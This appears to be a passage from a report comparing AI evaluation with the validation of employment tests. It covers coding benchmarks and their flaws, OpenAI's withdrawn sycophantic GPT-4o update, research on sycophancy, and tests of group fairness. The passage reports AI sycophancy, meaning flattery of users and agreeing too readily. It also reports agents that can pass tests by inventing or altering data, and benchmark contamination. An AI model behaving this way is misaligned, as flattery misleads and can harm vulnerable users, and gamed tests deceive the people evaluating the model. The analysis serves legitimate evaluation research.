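A correlation describes a whole list of agents, so it can't give any one of them a rank. Patel and colleagues therefore also propose a score for each agent:

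PV = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

Here Ȳ is the agent's average result on the benchmark, σ measures how much its rank moves between new settings, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its task results. The weights α, β and γ would come from data. An agent with a high average would lose points for being erratic. Patel and colleagues have proposed this formula but have not yet fitted the weights or used it to rank agents.

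The numbers come from a 2025 contest with 149 teams, a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. For planning tasks, the rank correlation between the leaderboard and the final evaluation was 0.69 among 20 teams, which suggests that the public ranking carried over fairly well, although average scores fell by 11.3 points. For tasks that agents had to carry out, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show much. If the teams in these comparisons were mostly the strongest ones, range restriction would also have lowered both correlations.

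The hidden tasks were still benchmark tasks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to what happens in real plants, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

### When developers lost their best model

A US export-control order inadvertently produced some data on outcomes from real use when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

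When Fable 5 was available, the share of its users' changes merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also looked at five occasions when developers moved to a newer Claude model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

This design avoids a common problem, because the same people lost and regained the model for reasons unrelated to their work. But merging was a poor criterion here. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers merged 95% themselves, typically within half an hour, which is a bit like validating a hiring test against employees' ratings of their own work. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were merging 93% of their changes within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 7 percentage points. Developers also used Fable 5 for only 27% of their changes after it returned, which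 would have diluted any benefit.

A monitor that only records whether changes were merged would also miss whether they needed fixes later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work.

Independent reviewers can be biased. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for dismissing changes as "AI slop" ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-written. If maintainers reject good code because of that feeling, the criterion is contaminated. METR reduced this risk by hiding the code's origin.

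### Faulty questions and leaked answers

The benchmarks also have faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers filter an older benchmark. In February 2026, it stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

Many of the hardest tasks had bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for extra features that the model had no reason to write. These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best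 score at the time was 80.9%.

This casts some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. METR checked 31 changes that failed, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid code on only one task. But it didn't choose those changes at random. If the tests rejected more good code than METR thought, its estimate of the gap is somewhat too large.

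OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check for contamination. All three reproduced original fixes or specific wording from some tasks.

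OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before a test. Leaked answers can change who ranks highest, as with the recruits who were coached for the ASVAB, so subtracting the same number of points from everyone won't correct the scores. The military could print new questions and keep them secret. SWE-bench's answers, however, were public before the benchmark existed. The closest its designers can get to a new test form is to use problems newer than the models' training data or problems that programmers write privately.

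Memorised code may also be of some use at work, unlike a memorised vocabulary question. A model that remembers the history of Django, a popular tool for building websites, may be better at fixing it. The model's score is most misleading for companies whose code has never been public.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' score on the full public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means that models were passing some of the broken tasks, partly because lax tests let incomplete fixes through. This also complicates Hua's result, because an 11-point advantage on a faulty benchmark may have overstated the real difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

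Scores also depend on the set-up used to test the model. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group whose test runs METR used, describes a February 2026 upgrade to the test environment, the software that runs the model and the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly after the upgrade.

### Benchmarks as work samples

The selection method closest to these benchmarks is the work sample, in which applicants do a piece of the job under standard conditions. A bricklayer might build a corner, and assessors would score it against a fixed standard. Employers usually defend work samples with content evidence.

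Work samples predict job performance moderately well. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated their validity at 0.54, the highest of any method they compared. Philip Roth and two colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.33 in 2005, and the 2022 review led by Paul Sackett used the same figure, just above its 0.31 for general cognitive ability. One likely reason the figure isn't higher is that applicants do only a few tasks on one day, while supervisors also care about qualities such as reliability and teamwork. These figures describe people and don't transfer directly to AI, but they are a reason not to assume that a benchmark is valid just because its tasks are real.

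A realistic task also needs a complete scoring rule. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, another coding benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter or invent data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must upload a list of users. Six tests check that its program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list.

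The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader work sample with a stricter standard. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

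Judging the finished product avoids rewarding code that passes its tests but that nobody wants, and a rise this large is very unlikely to come from inconsistent judging. However, a client can't just hand over 41% of their projects. They would need to know in advance which ones the agent will do well, or pay someone to check them all. The index also covers only work that people could sell as a separate project, so it leaves out much of an ordinary job, such as maintaining the same system for years.

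### No single job to analyse

A work sample starts from a job analysis, but a general-purpose model has no single job to analyze. Even within programming, benchmarks can misrepresent the work. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which professional programmers used AI agents. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks but well under half of the programmers' messages. In the other messages, they asked the agent to explain code, answer questions, plan, review or run things.

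A single company could use its own logs in this way to choose suitable tests, but the model's developer faces an open-ended list of jobs. Hua and colleagues offer a partial solution by sorting the task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, into 18 activities such as analysis and record-keeping. A benchmark could then state which activity it covers. The developer would still have a validity generalization problem like the GATB's, because good analysis in one setting may not carry over to another.

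There is also more than one reasonable criterion. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) imagine an organisation deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant that scores 89% on a benchmark and speeds up their work by 32%. They point out that senior engineers, junior engineers, security staff, managers and the people who use the finished software have different goals. For instance, a tool could help junior engineers finish faster while learning less, or save managers money while creating more work for the security team. An employer faces similar conflicts but can usually decide what it wants from a job. A developer can't decide for millions of customers, so it should probably report several outcomes separately.

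Users also choose which tasks to give a model, often according to what it does well. For example, a company with two models might sort its requests into easy and hard ones.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of its tasks that are hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 20% | 10% | 74% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The stronger model is better at both easy and hard tasks but has a lower overall success rate, because people trust it with more of the hard ones. A validation study that used overall success as its criterion would conclude that the benchmark had ranked the two models in the wrong order. Recording each task's difficulty would help, but someone has to judge the difficulty without knowing how the model did.

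The company could instead assign each new request to one of the models at random, which gives both the same mix of work. This should show which model is better for the company's current requests, but those requests can still change. As people learn what the stronger model can do, they may bring it problems they would once have handled themselves, and its success rate could fall even though the model hasn't changed.

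## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Maintainers can reject code, but nobody reviews most chatbot conversations in that way, and the outcome developers can collect most easily is whether the user liked the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because users in a trial had liked it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

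### What the checks before release found

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
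| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to choose between good quantitative results and the unease of a few testers. It released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

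According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a different account. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if staff had already identified the problem, OpenAI set aside a specific concern, not just a vague feeling, and could have tested for sycophancy before release. Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022.

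### How approval got into the training

To train a chatbot, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, each answer is scored on several reward signals, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

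The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks the changes looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated each change's effect.

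Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. Each answer gets a main score and an approval score, each out of 10, and the reward is their weighted average.

| | Main score | Approval score | Reward if approval counts for 20% | 30% | 40% |
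|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

If two changes each add 10 points to a starting weight of 20%, the candid answer stays ahead with either change alone, but the flattering answer moves ahead with both. Real training shifts a model's habits gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, but testing each change separately can still miss their combined effect.

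### Approval as a criterion

Approval is a deficient measure of a chatbot's usefulness because it leaves out whether the answer was honest and whether the user was better off a month later. It is also contaminated, because flattery can raise approval without making the answer more useful.

An independent check might have exposed this, but the A/B test used much the same measure as the training. Suppose that the approval signal in training and the approval measure in the A/B test each correlate at 0.2 with how much an answer helps the user and at 0.6 with how flattering it is. If help and flattery are unrelated and nothing else connects the two measures, they correlate with each other at 0.2² + 0.6², or 0.40. Nine-tenths of that correlation comes from flattery, though it could be mistaken for decent confirmation that the training signal measures help.

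OpenAI also looked at usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version every day. Coming back takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is good for someone. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit.

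### How well supervisors agree

Employment researchers have a similar problem, because the criterion they use most often is a supervisor's opinion. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, describe how an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers became the standard figure. It came from a 1996 analysis of 40 samples, although one study of managers supplied about three-quarters of the people. The same analysis found a correlation of 0.81 when supervisors rated the same people twice, so individual supervisors are fairly consistent even though two of them often disagree.

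Most later estimates are higher. Salgado and Moscoso found 0.61 for ratings that supervisors gave only for research, but 0.45 for ratings that affected decisions such as pay and promotion. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. All these figures are closer to the 0.60 that John Hunter assumed for the GATB than to the National Academies committee's 0.80, which looks more like the agreement between two ratings by the same supervisor.

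Supervisors can disagree about a worker and both be right. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues studied two samples of several hundred workers in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. They traced more than 49% of the variation in ratings to differences connected with the rater, and a little over 27% to workers' general performance. They point out that one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees them organising deliveries, so both ratings could be accurate. Nobody knows how much of the variation arises this way.

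An employer can reduce the random part by averaging. If two supervisors' ratings have a correlation of r, the average of k supervisors has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of 0.79, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.90. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so random disagreement was hardly an issue. Even if users' opinions of competing versions had a correlation of only 0.05, the average of 1,000 users would have a reliability of 0.98. But averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share, so if most people enjoy flattery, more ratings only make a developer more confident in the wrong answer.

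### Flattery works on supervisors too

Workers who flatter their bosses tend to get better ratings. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a stronger one on how much people liked the flatterer. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, found a correlation of 0.25 between job performance ratings and tactics such as flattery, favours and agreeing with the supervisor. One of the four samples behind that figure supplied about 90% of the people, but the three small samples, in which the tactics were definitely aimed at the supervisor, gave a similar correlation of 0.28.

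Peck and Levashina also compared interviewers with people who only watched the interview. Applicants' efforts to make a good impression correlated at 0.27 with interviewers' ratings and at 0.11 with observers' ratings, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real. If it is real, a developer should have someone other than the user grade a sample of conversations (with permission), because other people take less pleasure in reading praise for the user's business plan.

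Peck and Levashina note that charm is part of the work in some jobs, so it doesn't always contaminate a rating. A shop assistant who makes customers feel good is probably doing the job well, and a chatbot may reasonably be warm with someone who is upset. The developer has to decide when warmth is part of the chatbot's job before it can say whether a rating is biased.

Supervisors' ratings also vary with the race of the worker being rated. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985), the review of 74 studies that the GATB committee relied on, found that the effect was more likely in real workplaces where Black people made up a small share of the staff. An employer can at least compare supervisors with each other to look for such patterns, but a developer who receives a thumbs-up usually knows very little about the person who gave it.

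### Why drift monitoring would have missed the fault

The drift test proposed by Dolin and colleagues checks for a drop in performance. If a developer measures performance by the share of thumbs-up ratings, and that share rises from 80% to 83%, the test won't raise an alarm, no matter how small a drop the developer will tolerate. A monitor that compared users' requests before and after the update would probably not have raised an alarm either, because people were asking for much the same things as the week before.

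Monitoring ChatGPT's answers might have revealed longer replies or more praise. But OpenAI had meant to change ChatGPT's personality, so it expected the style to change. Someone would have had to decide beforehand that more praise was a bad sign.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a category of system failures that occur while every measurement in use looks normal. Such a failure is structural if no available signal could have revealed it, and incidental if a suitable measurement was possible but nobody had set it up. Of the 36 public incidents Bajaj reviewed, 53% were silent, meaning people found them only through audits, complaints or manual review. The true share is probably higher, since failures that nobody discovered can't be counted.

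The GPT-4o update fits the incidental type fairly well because sycophancy tests already existed, but it isn't a pure case because the expert testers did notice something. Their unease, like the Marine drill instructors' impression of their recruits, was imprecise but didn't depend on the faulty measure. The sensible response to such a warning is a quick test aimed at the suspected problem. For instance, the developer could ask both versions of the model to assess the same plans, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the old version gives the user undeserved praise 10% of the time, a company like OpenAI could run enough conversations in an afternoon, about 700 with each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

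It was mostly users who exposed the fault. They complained as soon as the update came out, and some posted examples. In one, a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Trial users may have liked the same behaviour because flattery is pleasant in a single answer and becomes tiresome or suspicious only with repetition. Alternatively, most users may still have liked it and only a minority complained, in which case a developer who counts approval would conclude that the minority was wrong.

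OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday night and restored the previous version over about 24 hours from Monday. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. A monitor that compares each version only with the one before can miss a problem that builds up over several updates, so it should also compare each version with a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of undeserved praise.

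The restored version matters because some users were seriously harmed in this period. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much sycophancy contributed, and some began before the April update, but they are a reason to treat flattery as more than an annoyance.

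### Which changes need new evidence

A hiring test normally stays the same until its publisher revises it, so a validity study still describes the test in use. A chatbot changes much more often; OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. A model's name doesn't always change when the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August document about updates to ChatGPT, distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month. ChatGPT had switched to the August version, while the company's coding tool still used the July one. A customer who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" would need to know which version they had tested.

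Employers don't repeat everything after each revision. A new form of the same test mainly needs equating, while a test that measures something new needs new evidence of validity. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a change in the job can also make old evidence out of date. Applying the same reasoning to a chatbot gives roughly this:

| What changed | Nearest case in employment testing | Evidence to collect |
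|---|---|---|
| A new reward signal, or a new weight on an old one | A test revised to measure different traits | The full set of behaviour tests, with extra ones for whatever the signal might encourage, and human review |
| Newer training data, with the same methods and rewards | A new form of the same test | The earlier evaluations again, plus some new tasks |
| The standing instructions | New directions or time limits for test takers | The same conversations under the old and new instructions |
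| Memory or another tool | New equipment in a work sample | Long conversations, and several sessions with the same simulated user |
| The users or their purposes, with an unchanged model | A change in the job | A new survey of what people use the model for, then tests of the new uses |

The change in the last row is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve a new release. OpenAI said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a primary focus. An evaluation that was adequate for homework and code could therefore have become inadequate even though the model stayed the same.

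An update often combines several changes. Five changes allow 32 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly. A developer can instead test the final combination and five versions that each leave out one change. If sycophancy falls sharply without the thumbs signal, that strongly suggests the signal contributed to it.

The employment guide's method is too slow for monitoring deployed AI when outcomes take months to appear. In Varghese and Clark's example, an employer waits six months before collecting performance data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, 18 weeks later. A six-month study begun in March would have finished after OpenAI had started selling a newer model.

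One way round this is to keep a small random group of users on the old version for a few months and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. The results would arrive too late to stop that release, but they could show whether the quick tests had correctly predicted if users would be better or worse off. After enough releases, the developer could learn which quick tests predict later outcomes. With only a few major versions a year, though, it would face the same shortage of data as anyone trying to calculate a validity coefficient for a benchmark. Until it has enough data, it has to rely partly on judgement and be ready to reverse a release quickly.

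### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It will help less with people who stay happy with a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right, so it doesn't replace a measure of honesty.

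OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after it withdrew the update. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

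### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, quotes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The two methods agree, which is encouraging. But a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%, a large difference for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

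*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. That would be hard to rule out with a test for obvious flattery or with ratings from the people being flattered.

In October 2025 OpenAI compared an updated default model with the August version and added new tests, including one for emotional reliance. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. This testing is closer to the revalidation that a changed test needs. However, language models graded the answers in at least some of these evaluations, so the results depend on those models' grading.

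Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy in other models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used 300 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Google's Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B 84% of the time. The gap may be partly misleading, because Gemma very strongly tended to pick option A. The researchers showed each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked A would score exactly 50%, however sycophantic it was in ordinary conversation.

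One form of sycophancy seems to begin in training after the initial stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Models that had only learned from text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user suggested a specific alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This broadly fits OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings were responsible for the update's sycophancy.

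Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not work reliably. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models' agreement shifted when a prompt's wording leaned one way or the other. Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes increased it. Having the model consider what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's instructions on that Sunday night was a reasonable emergency measure, but a developer who relies on such a change should measure its effect.

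Short tests can also make a model look better than it is. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), researchers chose questions that three models answered correctly even when the answer options were reordered. They then stated wrong opinions and counted how often at least one of these opinions changed a model's answer. All three models gave in more often over several rounds than in a single one. Psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 found a similar weakness. It recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o did but couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

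## Comparing chatbot answers across groups of users

A sycophancy score averages over all users, so it can't show whether a chatbot gives some groups worse answers than others. Employers look for group differences by comparing selection rates, which requires a yes-or-no decision, a pool of applicants and a record of who belongs to which group. A chatbot conversation may have none of these. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a bedtime story isn't applying for anything or being accepted or rejected, and the operator probably doesn't know their race.

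In October 2024 OpenAI published the first large attempt to compare a chatbot's answers across groups of users. Its researchers kept each request the same, changed the user's name and looked at how ChatGPT's answer changed. They studied what they called first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had looked at third-person fairness, where an institution uses AI to make decisions about other people.

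### How OpenAI compared the answers

ChatGPT often has a user's name, because people include it when they want help with an email, and the memory feature can carry it into later conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a method that goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers generate answers to one request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda.
2. They give the answers to an LLM judge, GPT-4o, without telling it the names, and ask whether the difference between the answers reflects a harmful stereotype.
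3. The judge looks for patterns across a large number of real ChatGPT conversations and passes on only the overall trends, so the researchers don't read private chats.
4. Human raters grade a set of public chats that the judge has also graded, to see whether they agree.

The study covered 66 tasks, six models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). Employers can't make this comparison with people, because the same person can't take a hiring test once as John and once as Amanda.

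A chatbot can also give two different answers to the same person, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. An evaluator can allow for this by counting the pairs that differ in the stereotyped direction and subtracting those that differ in the opposite direction, since chance differences should be about equally common in both directions.

### What OpenAI found

Names did not affect the overall quality of the answers, including how often they were accurate or contained invented facts. GPT-4o rated about 0.1% of all cases as showing a harmful stereotype. OpenAI also reported that less than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype, a figure that excludes cases where the name changed nothing.

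Stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks with long answers, and "Write a story" had the highest rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst model, reached about 2% on stories. The newer models were below 1% on every task. The article also says the study's charts suggest that the memory feature can increase gender bias.

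The judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender and less often about race. It also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. ChatGPT may produce fewer racial stereotypes, or the judge may be worse at recognising them. If the judge missed half of them, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

Even 90% agreement is hard to interpret when stereotypes are so rare. If one pair in 1,000 contained a stereotype, a judge that never found any would agree with a perfect human rater 99.9% of the time. A developer should instead report the share of stereotypes the judge catches and the share of harmless pairs it flags.

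### Different answers, worse answers and worse outcomes

OpenAI's study examined whether a chatbot's answers differ between groups and whether one group's answers are worse. These questions are easy to confuse with whether one group ends up worse off, which the study did not examine.

Suppose a user has a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre and asks whether that means anaemia. The World Health Organization's threshold is 13 for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant, so the right answer is yes for a man and no for a woman. A chatbot that told both that 12.5 is normal would treat them identically, but the man might ignore a sign of internal bleeding.

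The chatbot shouldn't guess the user's sex from a name, since it will sometimes be wrong. It could ask, or it could give everyone both thresholds, an identical answer that works for all users. So whether the answers differ doesn't settle whether they are equally good. Even if both users get the right answer, their outcomes may depend on whether they can afford to see a doctor.

Other differences are a matter of taste. In OpenAI's study, users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists, which some people would welcome and others wouldn't. The judge also flagged occasional differences in tone, detail and language complexity. Simpler language could be helpful or condescending, and a grader who sees only the text can't easily tell which.

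### The same test on newer models

OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, but the version in its 2026 system cards is narrower and doesn't compare racial groups. It uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias. The user gives a name typical of men or women and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still judges the answers.

OpenAI says it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives these scores, where lower is better. The last column multiplies them by ten to undo that division and treats the results as shares of answers.

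| Model | Published score | Implied rate on the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

With 600 prompts and one comparison for each, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's published score would be about 0.0025 either way. The scores of all three older models fall within that range, so there is little evidence that GPT-5.5 is better or worse than any of them. In July, OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.6 and published the result only as a chart.

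GPT-5.5's score of 11.2% probably can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.1% from 2024, because the comparison depends on a rough estimate that the difficult prompts provoke stereotypes ten times as often as ordinary ones. Under that estimate, GPT-5.5's rate in normal use would be about 1.1%, roughly ten times the 2024 figure. If the difficult prompts provoke stereotypes a hundred times as often, its rate in normal use would be about 0.1%, the same as in 2024.

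Keeping the same judge makes the scores easier to compare, but the human raters checked GPT-4o's grading on answers from 2024, and newer models may write in ways that it grades less accurately. The prompts are also ones that GPT-4o-mini handled badly, so they can show whether a new model repeats those mistakes but may miss new ones.

### A name is only one clue

People reveal who they are in many ways besides their names. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a 2026 paper on how earlier conversation affects a model's answers, treats the subjects people talk about as one such clue. Changing the name leaves all these other clues in place. If a user has been asking about her own pregnancy and her name is changed to Brian, the conversation may make little sense, and the model's answer won't show how it treats men.

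The type of clue also affects the result. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that stated people's race and gender with prompts that only gave them culturally typical names. It measured net bias, the percentage of answers that shifted in a person's favour minus the percentage that shifted against them. Most models had less net bias with names, so a test based on names could underestimate the bias that people face when they state their race or gender directly. Net bias can also hide shifts that cancel out, because a model that shifts 20% of its answers in a group's favour and 20% against it scores zero.

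*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title. A developer who finds no bias with one kind of demographic cue should test at least one other before concluding that a model treats groups alike.

Comparing answers by name also leaves some people out. *Moral Safety in LLMs* found no established list of non-binary names for every racial group, so it used names that are unisex within each culture. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one user with an androgynous name said that ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names. OpenAI compared male and female names, so it wouldn't have found this problem.

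User reports like this one can reveal faults, but they can't show how common those faults are. A user sees only their own answer and has nothing to compare it with. Some of the people interviewed knew about ChatGPT's biases only from friends or Reddit.

### What an impact ratio would need

To calculate an impact ratio for a chatbot, a monitor has to decide what counts as being selected. The obvious choice is getting an acceptable answer. Suppose that 0.5% of answers to group A and 0.8% of answers to group B are harmful.

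| What the monitor counts | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.997 |
| Harmful answers | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Users with no harmful answer in their first 100 | 61% | 45% | 0.74 |
| Users with no harmful answer in their first 500 | 8% | 2% | 0.22 |

The last two rows assume that every answer carries the same independent risk. All four rows describe the same chatbot, which easily passes the four-fifths rule if the monitor counts acceptable answers but fails badly if the monitor counts users who avoid harm over 500 answers. On the first measure, more than 20.4% of group B's answers would have to be harmful, about 41 times group A's rate, before the chatbot failed.

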